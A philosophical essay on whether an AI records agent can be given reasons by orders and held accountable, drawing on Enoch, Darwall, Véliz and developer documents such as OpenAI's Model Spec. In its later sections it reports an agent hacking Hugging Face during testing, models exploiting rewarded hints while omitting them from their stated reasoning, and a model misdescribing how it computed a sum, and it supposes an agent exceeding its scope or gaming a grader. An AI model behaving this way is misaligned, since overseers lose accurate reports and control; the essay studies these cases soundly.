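Suppose the manager puts an artificial agent in charge of the archive's records. It reads incoming letters and court papers, answers people who ask to see their files, and deletes records when their retention periods end. She forwards it the ruling in the tenants' case and tells it to keep these records for seven years, and it does. A timer would have kept them too, so this doesn't show that anyone has given the agent a reason.

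On Enoch's account, the answer depends partly on the manager's intentions. The judges addressed the archive and may never have heard of the agent, so she is the one who might be giving it a reason. She attempts this only if she intends the agent to have a reason and to recognise this, and intends its recognition to matter. If she writes the message as she would set a timer, wanting only that the files survive, she hasn't made the attempt. A colleague who thinks of the agent as a capable assistant might be attempting to give it a reason when sending the same words.

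It seems odd that the agent's reasons could depend on which of them wrote the message. Kokešová (2023), in *Robustní poskytování důvodů vs. pouhé spouštění důvodů*, discusses a similar case of Enoch's, in which a policewoman is only practising the word "stop" and a driver takes it for an order. Kokešová thinks the driver apparently receives a reason robustly, because the possibility that the words carry an intention triggers a reason to treat them as if they did. This fits badly with Enoch's conditions, since the policewoman didn't intend to give anyone a reason. She seems only to have triggered a reason the driver already had, to stop when the police appear to order it. Likewise, a manager who thinks of her agent as a timer could at most trigger a reason that it already has.

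### Recognising an order

If the manager does intend to give the agent a reason, can the agent recognise her intention? The files include a letter from 1952 that ends "burn this when you have read it". A competent agent will catalogue the letter and not destroy it. To do that, it has to distinguish words addressed to it from words addressed to somebody else, which no timer can do.

On the view Gudmunsen (2023) defends in *Artificial Moral Agency*, an ability of this kind could be enough, because a belief or an intention just is a state that plays the right part in how a system works. If some state of the agent registers that the manager means the agent to keep the records, and affects what the agent does as that belief would, the agent recognises her intention. Gudmunsen thinks many artificial agents already have states of this kind, and compares them to groups, whose intentions many philosophers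 explain in the same way. Anyone who says that a court intends to bind an archive may be relying on a similar explanation.

The philosopher John Searle disagrees. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, he argues that a program only manipulates symbols, which mean nothing to it, and that any understanding a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. Searle could still accept that courts have intentions, because judges understand what they are voting on, so the comparison with groups is weaker than it looks. But the manager cares whether an agent catalogues the old letter or burns it, and Searle's argument applies equally to both agents.

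Enoch's conditions don't mention consciousness. Gudmunsen argues that even moral agency doesn't require it, because people competently judge whether non-humans are moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. This is suggestive, but moral agency could still require consciousness even if people find it hard to check for.

### How complex a mind must be

To be given a reason in Enoch's sense, an agent has to recognise that the speaker intends to give it one. A dog that sits when its owner says "sit" may have noticed that she wants it to sit, or may only expect a biscuit. Neither seems to be the same as recognising that she intends to give it a reason.

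Enoch raised a related problem in *Giving Practical Reasons*. Small children and perhaps animals seem to make requests, though they don't seem able to form the complicated intentions his account requires. According to Kokešová, he suggested two solutions and was happy with neither. She proposes that children and animals don't really make requests, but express needs and wishes, or plead. On her view, pleading is an attempt to move someone and doesn't create a new normative reason.

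Kokešová draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as an alcoholic's desire to drink, and second-order desires, such as his desire not to want a drink. A dog that longs to tear up the newspaper may refrain because it fears punishment, but this shows only that one of its desires is stronger than the other. An adult can also ask whether tearing up the newspaper is wrong, and can still believe it is wrong while doing it. Kokešová uses "small children" to mean those who can't yet think about what they should do, whatever their age.

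Kokešová's evidence is that most people would rescue a small child from mortal danger even if the child asked them not to, but would be more willing to respect an adult's refusal. She infers that only the adult's request gives others a reason. The example doesn't show this, because the child's request might give a weak reason that the danger easily outweighs. If a child asks for one bedtime story instead of another, the parent seems to have some reason to choose it, although Kokešová could say that the parent has only learned what the child wants.

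In a footnote, she extends her view to those who receive orders. If small children don't think in normative terms, nobody can give them reasons robustly either, and telling them to do things only triggers or points out reasons. She adds that Enoch has doubts about this too.

A toddler obviously wants things but has little idea of what it ought to do, whereas an agent built on a language model, like the archive's, can discuss its duties at length, though it is unclear whether it wants anything. If Kokešová's test is whether the agent can use the concept of a reason, the agent might pass. It could tell the manager that the statute seems to require only five years but that it should keep the records until she decides otherwise. This would distinguish what it would have concluded alone from what it should do after her order. If the test is whether the agent has desires about its own desires,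 talking fluently about duties doesn't show that it passes. Nor does having a second program that checks its actions and blocks some of them, since the check might simply be stronger than what it blocks, like the dog's fear.

There may be less demanding ways of having reasons. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that we over-intellectualise the mind if we assume that reasons for action must involve concepts. Even if she is right, an animal with reasons to act may not grasp anyone's intention to give it another reason. Opening the door on a wet day could trigger a dog's reason to come inside without being an instance of robust reason-giving.

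### Whose instructions count

Recognizing an order plays the right part in a decision only if it matters who gave the order. Developers already write down whose instructions they want their systems to follow. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

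OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the revision, explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. Users can't override the hard safety rules, but a user who asks the model to make fun of him can generally override its default against abuse. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi finds this "chain of command" fundamentally unchanged by the revision. The Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions, which rank highest.

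In the archive example, the company that built the records software would be the developer and the manager would be the user. The court has no rank of its own. Its ruling reaches the agent as a document, and it counts because the manager has told the agent to follow it, or because of the Spec's provisions against breaking the law, which thezvi says the revision emphasises more.

Because an instruction's rank depends on who gave it, OpenAI seems to want its models to treat instructions much like content-independent reasons. One of its examples also resembles Raz's exclusionary reasons. As Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes it, an agent booking a business trip to London first sets out a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It must then stay within both limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user. If a better flight brought the total to $4,100,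 its advantages would still exist, but the agent could not act on them.

However, OpenAI wants its models to understand what the company, developers and users want and value, rather than obey every instruction literally, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In another example that Clubic reports, a user has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check with him and order it if he confirms the exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask. To get both cases right, the model has to work out what he meant his first instruction to do, which is close to the recognition that Enoch requires.

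The Spec also explains why models should neither follow instructions blindly nor overrule them. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI argues that a model which takes instructions only literally will fail in cases people didn't foresee, where they most need its abilities. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". A model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to the user.

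Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its family of models, also sets out principles to guide a model's behaviour. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. On Enoch's account, a list of whose orders a model should follow can't create a reason to follow them. An emphasis on character could get a model to respond to the reasons behind the list, such as people's interest in making their own decisions. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* similarly calls for models that understand human values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

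These documents describe what developers hope for. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### Compliance that training rewarded

Developers try to produce this behaviour partly by having graders score a model's outputs and then adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. One objection is that an agent rewarded in training for obeying may treat every order as an incentive. You treat Enoch's request that way when you read his draft only to keep the head of department happy, and the request then doesn't work as he intended.

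A system trained to score well may have learned to do whatever scores well. The manager's message would then be useful information about what a grader would approve of. The agent would act the same way if it got this information elsewhere, so the manager's intention would matter as little as the robber's. *How Requests Create Reasons* analyses a similar case, in which someone helps only because an onlooker will think highly of them. The request does create a reason, but the reason depends on the onlooker's esteem and not directly on the asker's will.

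The opposite answer is that the objection rests on a confusion between how the agent came to follow orders and what it responds to when it follows one. When you read the draft to please the head of department, you are thinking about her, but an agent at work in the archive may have no state that represents a grader, and there may not be one. Similarly, many people keep their promises partly because their parents praised them for it as children. A woman who keeps a promise to a friend who has since died needn't be looking for praise, even if she would never have become so reliable without it.

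The second answer seems right that a history of rewards doesn't turn every order into an incentive. But it doesn't follow that the order works as Enoch requires, because training might have produced only a habit of keeping files whenever a message of a certain form arrives. The agent would then be unlike both the woman who keeps her promise and the person who reads the draft to please the head of department. It might also treat some orders as incentives and follow others from habit.

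Suppose the agent learns that the technician who scores its work likes a nearly empty server. If it starts deleting the tenants' records, it was probably treating the manager's order as a guide to its score. If it keeps them, that is some evidence that the order itself matters to it, though it might also keep them because its training penalised disobedience more heavily than a full server.

### What its behaviour can show

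AI systems sometimes break the limits people set for them. CNA reports that OpenAI disclosed one such case, in which an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face during testing. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.

A failure of this kind could have several causes. Suppose the manager asks the archive's agent to sort some boxes of scanned files, and it deletes the duplicates as well. It may not have registered that sorting doesn't include deleting, or it may have registered the limit but given it less weight than finishing the job. It may also have applied the limit to its own actions but not to those of another program it called on for help, which thezvi says the new Spec explicitly rules out. Only in the first case did it fail to recognise what the manager intended. None of these causes shows that the agent had no reason to stay within its limits, since employees exceed their authority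 too and we don't conclude that they had no reason to respect it.

Perfect obedience would show just as little, because a timer never exceeds its authority. It is more informative to change one thing at a time and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the sentence "keep the tenants' records for seven years" reaches the agent in three ways:

- The manager sends it as an instruction.
- It appears in an old letter that the agent is filing.
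- The manager sends it, and later writes that the court has withdrawn its order.

An agent that responds only to the wording will keep the records for seven years in every case. An agent that responds only to the merits of the instruction will keep them for however long it thinks best, whoever wrote the sentence. An agent that responds to the source will obey the manager, file the letter without treating it as an order, and go back to the old retention period after the withdrawal.

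This third pattern wouldn't be enough, because an email filter can also treat messages differently depending on the sender. We would also need cases where the same sender has different intentions. For example, if the manager writes, after a long day with the boxes, that somebody should just burn the lot, the agent should realise that she isn't telling it to burn them.

The developer's instructions can make such evidence harder to interpret. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model launched on 17 November, suggests prompts that tell the model to stop and ask when the scope of a task changes significantly, and to check before irreversible or destructive actions. If the archive's agent asks before deleting the last copy of a file, it may be responding to the fact that nobody could restore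 the file, or only to the prompt. Testing the agent without the prompt would help show which, although training might have taught it the same rule.

At best, these tests would show what the agent treats as a reason, not whether it has one. The manager treated the clerk's forged ruling as an order and obeyed it, but the clerk hadn't given her a duty.

### Whether reasons apply to the agent at all

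An order gives the agent a reason only if the agent already had a background reason that the order could trigger. On one view, all the relevant reasons belong to people. The *Model Spec* (2025), in a version OpenAI has since replaced, described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool". If that is right, the agent has no more reasons than the shredder does, and the ruling instead gives the manager a reason to keep the records and therefore to make sure that her tools keep them.

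On the other view, a fact can count in favour of an action for anything able to take that action. A leak would hurt the people named in the files, which favours securing the files. The agent can do this by encrypting them, so on this view it has a reason to. But a shredder can also protect someone, by jamming before it destroys evidence they need, and nobody thinks the shredder has a reason to jam.

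Robertson, in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, calls the following principle the Practicality Thesis: you have a reason to do something only if you can act for that reason. If the thesis is true, the shredder would have no reasons. But the thesis is controversial. If your friends have planned a surprise party for you at home, you seem to have a reason to go home, but you couldn't go home for that reason without spoiling the surprise. This example doesn't support the idea that shredders have reasons, though, because it involves someone who can act for many other reasons.

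Keil's *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* discusses Hans-Johann Glock's argument that animals can act for reasons, provided that we think of reasons in an "objectivist" way, roughly as facts about the situation rather than states of mind. If a dog can come inside because it is raining, perhaps an artificial agent can encrypt a file because it contains home addresses. Gudmunsen argues that artificial agents can in principle respond even to moral reasons, though normally not while also being autonomous, which matters for whether they are responsible for what they do.

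Even if the agent has some reasons, it needs one that supports following the manager's orders, and most of the possible reasons for obeying the court don't apply to it. The archive may have agreed to accept the court's decision, but the agent never agreed to anything. It also wasn't a party to a hearing whose result it might, in fairness, have to accept. *How Requests Create Reasons* holds that requests work by making more specific a duty the recipient already has. If so, a request gives the agent no reason unless it already has duties.

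Kokešová points out that one robustly given reason can trigger another. For example, if a local agrees to answer a tourist's question, the question triggers the promise. Perhaps OpenAI gives the agent a reason to follow users' instructions, and the manager's order then triggers that reason. But the agent would also need a reason to do as OpenAI says, and on Enoch's account the chain has to end in a reason that nobody gave the agent.

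Accuracy is a better candidate, because Raz's test doesn't require consent. If the agent has reasons at all, and would act on them better by following the manager than by using its own judgement, it has reason to follow her. This reason weakens as agents improve. An agent that read statutes better than the manager or the court would have little reason of this kind to obey them.

OpenAI's explanation relies more on human agency than on human accuracy, and thezvi takes OpenAI's position to be that people should stay in control even when AI systems outperform them. This resembles Raz's independence condition, which protects decisions that are more important for people to make themselves than to get right. How long an archive keeps its records isn't such a decision when either a manager or a court could make it. It might be when either people or the systems that work for them could make it, since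 the people named in the files can argue with a manager or a court but may have no way to argue with a program.

If the agent can have reasons, a reason not to take such decisions away from people could therefore apply to it even when it knows better. Suppose the agent discovers the repealed amendment. The manager has to decide whether to follow a court that she knows is wrong, while the agent has to decide whether to take the question away from both her and the court. A reason to leave decisions to people would count against doing so. The agent could still tell the manager what it had found, as OpenAI wants its models to do when they disagree, and let her decide whether to appeal.

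## Whether an artificial agent can be held accountable in Darwall's sense

The archive's agent handles requests to see files. Suppose a woman named in the records wrote last year to say that nobody was to see her address. The agent filed her letter. Last week it sent her whole file, address included, to a man who said he was researching the history of her building. She writes again to ask the agent why it did that and to tell it not to do it again.

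On Darwall's account, an artificial agent is accountable to a person only if it has second-personal competence. It must be able to recognise her demand as legitimate, act on the demand for that reason and hold itself to it. An agent that can do all this may also have the authority to make demands of her.

### Recognising the demand and acting on it

An agent built on a language model can tell that the woman is making a demand and explain why she, and not the researcher, may decide who sees her address. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argued that algorithms aren't moral agents. Her examples included programs that select job candidates or estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime, and she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. But the archive's agent might well stop answering the researcher once the woman explains that a violent former husband is looking for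 her. According to Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the best current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

An agent can reason well about morality without recognising anyone's authority. Véliz points out that psychopaths can discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is right without any conviction of their own. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, who apply Darwall's ideas to corporations in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, describe what might be missing. A man who learns that he is harassing a woman might stop only because harassment is bad for anyone, without acknowledging that she in particular has a claim on him.

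We could look for the same gap in the agent by changing the woman's letter. In one version she mentions her former husband. In another she says only that the address is hers and the agent is not to give it out. An agent that weighs only harm would protect the address in the first version, but might release it in the second if it judged the researcher harmless. An agent that protects the address in both may be responding to her authority. Or it may have learned that complaints lower its score, in which case it treats her as some companies treat their critics, who matter to them only because bad publicity hurts sales.

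Véliz doubts that a being without feelings could respond to some of these reasons. She imagines a moral zombie, which behaves exactly like a moral agent but feels nothing. Suppose someone asks the zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. Véliz thinks it is unclear whether a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to that reason when it moves.

Véliz may be right about the pain, but the man in Darwall's example can understand whose foot he is standing on without knowing what pain is like. Likewise, the agent may be able to understand whose address it is without knowing what fear is like. Véliz could reply that only someone who has suffered can see why people have such claims. But a clerk can respect a stranger's wish for secrecy without understanding the reason for it.

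### Whether it can hold itself responsible without guilt

It is harder to see how the agent could hold itself to the woman's demand. People do this partly by feeling guilty when they fail, and the agent may not feel anything.

Véliz argues that accountability requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Someone who is accountable can recognise other people's claims and guide their conduct by them, and is open to blame if they don't. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone don't move anyone to do this, so an accountable being has to care about the claims. She thinks a being that feels nothing can't care about anything, and that its "values" are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. When the agent registers that it has failed the woman, it detects a mismatch between the list and what happened but isn't bothered by it.

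Punishing the agent would be pointless for the same reason. Véliz writes that locking a robot in a cell might make a good show, but losing freedom can punish only a being that values it.

The philosopher David Shoemaker, whose argument Morrison and colleagues report, explains why this should matter to the woman. He thinks angry blame demands remorse, the pain of seeing what you did to someone from that person's point of view. Remorse allows her to let go of her anger and forgive. The agent can send her an excellent apology because it has learned from many human apologies how a remorseful person writes. But if it feels no such pain, it hasn't given her what she was asking for. It might also have produced the same words even if it had registered nothing about what it did to her.

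This is a strong case, but it relies on several effects of guilt, one of which is to make people change. Morrison and colleagues also report the philosopher Amy Sepinwall's view that blame works by making wrongdoers uncomfortable enough to behave differently. The agent could change without discomfort, for example by checking every file for such letters before releasing it. In any case, Darwall considers the good effects of guilt the wrong kind of reason.

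Guilt also shows that an apology is sincere. Morrison and colleagues reply that we can't observe other people's feelings directly either, so the most we can have is a credible signal of sincerity. An apology from a language model is a poor signal, since the model can produce fluent apologies effortlessly. Its later conduct would be a better signal, especially when nobody seems to be checking.

But holding oneself responsible may also consist in feeling guilty. Morrison and colleagues suggest that an agent can hold itself responsible by concluding that guilt would be appropriate, whether or not it feels any. In support, they say that some autistic people recognise others' moral authority without having the standard emotional responses. This comparison gives their view little support, because autistic people feel pain and can feel guilty. It could show at most that accountability doesn't require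 the usual kind of empathy.

Correcting mistakes can't be enough for holding yourself responsible, because a thermostat does that. Suppose the agent discovers the release before the woman does. It writes to tell her, doesn't blame the archive's confusing filing rules, asks the researcher to destroy his copy, and warns the manager that other files may have the same problem. This is more than a thermostat does, and most of what we would want from a guilty employee. Someone who thinks that holding yourself responsible is a matter of what you judge and do could say that the agent has done it. Véliz would say that the agent has only behaved as if it held itself responsible.

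Her conclusion about actual systems also depends on the claim that they aren't sentient, which she admits she can't prove. She thinks those who believe in sentient algorithms bear the burden of proof, and that sentience may require a body like ours. If an artificial agent were sentient, it could meet her condition.

Gudmunsen doesn't make consciousness a condition, but he thinks a system isn't responsible for what it does if it gives correct answers to moral questions by deferring to the judgement of others. He also thinks artificial agents usually lack autonomy because they were designed, though some kinds of design might avoid this. Being shaped by someone else doesn't always excuse an agent, since parents shape their children's values and we don't excuse the children for ever. Comparing a designed agent to the hypnotised person whom Darwall couldn't hold responsible is most convincing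 when the agent can't question what its developer taught it. The comparison is weaker if the woman's letter can lead the agent to criticise its own rule for releasing files.

### Answering and correcting

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, starts from our practices instead of the agent's inner life. People worry that AI systems will open a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no human is clearly to blame. Tigard thinks contemporary accounts of responsibility show how we might hold the machines themselves responsible. In a later article, Tigard describes two competing views of what makes someone responsible. The first is that responsibility is a set of facts we could discover about them. The second, which leaves more room for machines, is that responsibility depends more on how others react to them and deal with them.

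If we adopt it, the archive can hold its agent responsible in a fairly modest way. The woman complains, and the agent explains what it did. The manager marks the release as wrong, the developer uses the correction in training, and the agent stops making such releases. This may be most of what the woman wanted. Tigard acknowledges that such sanctions are less likely to work on a system with greater general intelligence than people.

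Tigard also grants that this departs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to natural moral agents. Darwall would say that it leaves out accountability altogether. The manager has a good reason to treat the agent as responsible, because it will then behave better, but she would have the same reason if it were a timer with a feedback button. Véliz worries, more practically, that blaming the machine lets off the people who built it and were supposed to supervise it.

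So the capacity to answer and correct could make the agent accountable in Darwall's sense only if the agent answers because the woman is entitled to an answer. Tigard's practice doesn't require this. The archive might still be right to adopt it, but doing so wouldn't show that the agent owes her anything.

### The comparison with corporations

People call companies to account even though companies feel nothing. In April 2017, a doctor named David Dao was seriously injured when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame him, which made people angrier. Morrison and colleagues argue that people who express such indignation are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the company is itself a moral agent.

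Morrison and colleagues set three conditions for a company to be accountable in Darwall's sense. People must be able to form attitudes such as resentment towards it, and to start a dialogue with it by expressing them. The company must also be able to acknowledge other people's authority, which means treating them as sources of reasons, considering its own conduct from their standpoint, and responding appropriately. If it has done wrong, it must admit this, make amends and commit itself to change. Morrison and colleagues don't claim that any company meets all three conditions.

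People get angry with both software and hurricanes, but Morrison and colleagues don't count anger at a hurricane as resentment, because a hurricane can't take part in a dialogue. The archive's agent can, but their condition requires more than the ability to converse. They say that a complaint reaches a company only if the company has a formal process for considering it. Hiring someone to read comments on Twitter isn't enough unless that person has to pass them on to the people who govern the company.

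The agent might fail this condition even though it reads the woman's letter within seconds. Suppose the copy of the agent that replies to her keeps no memory of the exchange and can't affect how other copies handle tomorrow's requests. That copy is like the person who reads the comments and tells nobody. It can say that it will never release her address again, but it can't commit the agent to anything. The archive could fix this by keeping a log of complaints that every copy must consult before releasing a file. Whether the agent is accountable would then depend partly on how the archive sets it up, just as Morrison and colleagues think that corporate moral agency is partly a matter of policy.

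An agent with a perfect memory could still fail to acknowledge anyone's authority. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity, ImpactCo, which runs excellent schools. When it learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils, it covers up the abuse to protect its funding. ImpactCo can deliberate, revise its goals and stick to its decisions. It even weighs justice for the children against its mission. But the children count in its deliberations only insofar as they affect the mission, so it doesn't treat them as people with claims on it. A very capable agent that cared only about finishing its tasks would have the same defect.

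The comparison with companies is weakest on how the agent could consider its conduct from the woman's standpoint. Morrison and colleagues think the best answer for a company is that its members can do this and the company combines their judgements. A diverse board might do it better than any one person. The archive's agent has no members, and although it learned from the writing of many people, none of them was thinking about this woman and her address.

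One might reply that it shouldn't matter whether people carry out the steps of a process, as long as the process has the right function. Morrison and colleagues say that a company needs only the functional equivalent of a person's deliberation.

The people who deliberate for a company might matter because they know what guilt is. When a board concludes that guilt would be appropriate, some of its members may feel it. Morrison and colleagues don't infer from this that the company itself has feelings, but it means that companies aren't an example of accountability in which nobody feels anything. Véliz could therefore accept that United was accountable to Dao and still deny that the archive's agent is accountable to the woman. The corporate comparison gives her a reason to stop requiring that the accountable party itself feel, but no reason to stop requiring that somebody involved in its deliberation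 does.

### Whether its explanations are true

Suppose the agent tells the woman that it released her file because the researcher seemed to have a legitimate purpose. If it actually released the file because his message had "urgent" in the subject line, it hasn't answered for what it did. Several experiments from 2025 bear on how far we can trust such explanations.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers took the hint to have influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers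 also trained a model in settings where hints pointed to wrong answers that earned a reward. It learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

These models left things out of their working, which isn't quite the same as answering falsely when asked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where researchers did ask. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It seems to have reported how people usually explain such sums rather than how it had reached the answer.

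Other results are more encouraging. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o on example choices between things such as flats or loans. The choices followed randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light mattered relative to quiet, but the examples never stated these weights. When asked, the models could report with some accuracy how much weight they gave to each feature. Further training on explaining their choices made the reports more accurate, including for choices that this training hadn't covered.

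An experiment in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) is closest to the woman's question. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he also inserted a representation of the word into the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it would make up a reason for having chosen it. So the model seems to have used some trace of its earlier states, and not only the text. In a related test, the best model noticed and named an inserted concept in only about 20% of trials.

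All of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and short tasks very unlike a week of work in an archive. They also don't show how accurate an agent's explanations must be for it to count as accountable. People are often wrong about why they acted, and we still expect them to answer for what they did. Even so, a person who explained only a quarter of what had influenced them would be frustrating to question. The woman shouldn't rely on the agent's letter alone. The manager could send the agent the researcher's request again, on a test copy of the file, with the word "urgent" removed. If the agent now withholds the address, its explanation was at best incomplete.

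### Whether it could make demands of us

Suppose that the agent passes these tests, and the woman is right to hold it accountable. Darwall argued that a sergeant who holds a private responsible must credit him with an authority they share. *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint* (Isern-Mas and Gomila, 2020) describes the interaction Darwall has in mind as one between "two mutually recognized agents". Darwall counts the concept of a person among the moral concepts that essentially involve second-personal reasons in *Authority and Second-Personal Reasons for Acting*. An accountable agent would therefore seem to be a person, with some standing to make claims on the woman and the manager.

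Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, accept a conclusion of this kind, though they start from John Rawls rather than Darwall. On Rawls's political conception, anyone with two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, is a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that feels nothing could in principle have both. They say such a system would share our moral status and be a source of valid claims in its own right.

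Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reasons in the opposite direction. He thinks that cooperative speakers show each other a kind of respect by caring about getting things right for each other, and that we ought to respect those who respect us. Since we don't owe large language models this kind of respect, he concludes that they aren't cooperative speakers. Someone could argue in the same way that the agent isn't accountable, because if it were, it could make claims on us, and it can't.

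Both arguments accept that standing is reciprocal, so the choice between them depends on how sure we are that the agent has no claims. If our only reason for being sure is that it is a machine, we have assumed what we were supposed to show. Véliz offers an independent reason, which is that nothing matters to a being without feelings, so it is hard to see what its claims would protect. That seems a good reason to doubt that the agent could demand not to be switched off, but it is less clear that it rules out every claim.

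For example, the manager might blame the agent for a release that she ordered herself. If she demands an explanation and then refuses to read it, she isn't holding the agent accountable. Anyone who is accountable seems to have at least the standing to give an answer and have others consider it. This follows fairly directly from Darwall's account, and such standing is much less than equal membership of society.

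A harder case arises when the manager tells the agent to write to the woman that a server fault released her file. An accountable agent should refuse, and might say that the manager has no right to ask. The agent could object for the woman's sake without having any claim of its own, even though the objection sounds like a demand made on its own behalf. The lie would wrong her, and Darwall allows one party to make a demand as another's representative.

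## What binds an agent that cannot itself be held accountable

Suppose the archive's agent lacks second-personal competence, so it can recognise who is making a demand but can't hold itself to one. On Darwall's account, the court then has no authority over the agent. This may seem to imply that the agent should treat the ruling only as evidence, as Hurd thinks everyone should. If so, once it has found the repealed amendment, it should delete the tenants' records after five years.

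But the agent works for an archive that lost a court case. After finding the amendment, the agent may think there is only a 10% chance that the statute requires keeping the records for seven years, and still be 99% sure that the court ordered the archive to do so. If the order binds the archive, it can matter to the agent's task as more than evidence, even if it doesn't bind the agent. Similarly, a courier can deliver a present that somebody else promised to a child, without having promised anything himself. But if Hurd is right about the archive too, the order gives the archive no duty for the agent to help carry out.

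### Acting for the company

Suppose a company runs the archive. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) uses "proxy agency" for the capacity to act through another, as a company does when it files for bankruptcy through a law firm. Our company likewise keeps its records through the agent.

The manager has to turn the company's duty into a task, such as not deleting the records on a certain list before a certain date, and should include the duty's limits. Even if the company thinks privacy matters more, it may not delete the records, so the agent shouldn't either, however well it weighs privacy. If thieves are about to seize the records, the company may destroy them, so the agent needs to know whom to ask in an emergency. If the court withdraws its order, the task ends.

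The company's accountability doesn't pass to the agent. If the agent deletes the records, the company has failed to do what the court ordered, even if the manager's instructions were clear. The company has to explain itself and pay the fine. A human clerk who deleted the records would also have to answer to the company, and perhaps to the court, but the agent can't answer for what it did as a clerk could.

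This affects some explanations of why the company is accountable. Saba Bazargan-Forward divides acting between a deliberator, who decides what to do, and an executor, who promises to carry out her decisions. As Olle Blomberg describes this view, the deliberator is accountable for what the executor does in accordance with that promise, because she controls the purpose of the executor's action. An agent that can't hold itself to a demand presumably can't promise anything. But the manager can still change what the agent is trying to do by sending it a message, and she probably has more control over it than she would over a clerk. It would be strange if the company weren't accountable just because the agent had made no promise.

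The law of agency, which governs how one person acts for another, doesn't straightforwardly apply either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under the common law, though it mentions the suggestion that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recommends using agency law as a guide to harms that developers should avoid and goals they should meet. One of these goals is loyalty, which, according to the article, computer scientists have neglected.

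Suppose the company no longer wants to pay for storage and tells the agent to ignore the ruling. The agent should then delete the records if its task depends on what the company wants, but not if it depends on what the company has a duty to do, because the company can't release itself from a court order. A human clerk would have his own grounds to refuse, since he has duties himself and might have to answer for helping the company defy a court, but the agent has no duties of its own to appeal to.

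The company's duty explains what the agent should do when the company means to comply, but it doesn't explain why the agent should refuse an order to delete the records. An agent that serves only the company, and keeps records the company has told it to delete, seems to be acting for the tenants or the court rather than out of loyalty to the company. A good lawyer's refusal to shred evidence for a client is different, because a lawyer also has duties to the court.

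If the agent ought to refuse, it could simply decline to delete the records and tell the manager why. She would then be free to delete them herself and answer for it. Locking her out of the server would be much harder to justify.

### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al. 2025) proposes that developers build agents to refuse in such cases. On its view, agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) says that before anyone entrusts agents with government power, it is essential to verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. A minister who wants to destroy incriminating files currently needs clerks willing to do it, and some may refuse, but a thousand copies of an obedient agent would all comply.

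Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes the proposal's central innovation as "legal actorship" without legal personhood. The law would place duties on AI agents but not give them the full rights of persons. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues instead that artificial agents should have rights similar to those of corporations if they meet the conditions under which we recognise corporations as agents. She holds that rights come with duties, so an agent with the right to make a contract would also have a duty to perform it.

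Giving AI agents legal duties could make it easier to hold a founder liable for what they do, even if the company already has duties of its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hires AI agents instead of staff and lets them run the business without oversight. Holding the founder vicariously liable may be difficult, because an employer is usually vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a wrong, and an agent with no legal duties can't commit one. But the agents' behaviour can still be judged against legal standards, whatever their legal status. If the law set such standards, a court could find that an agent had broken one and make the founder pay, without proof that he knew about it.

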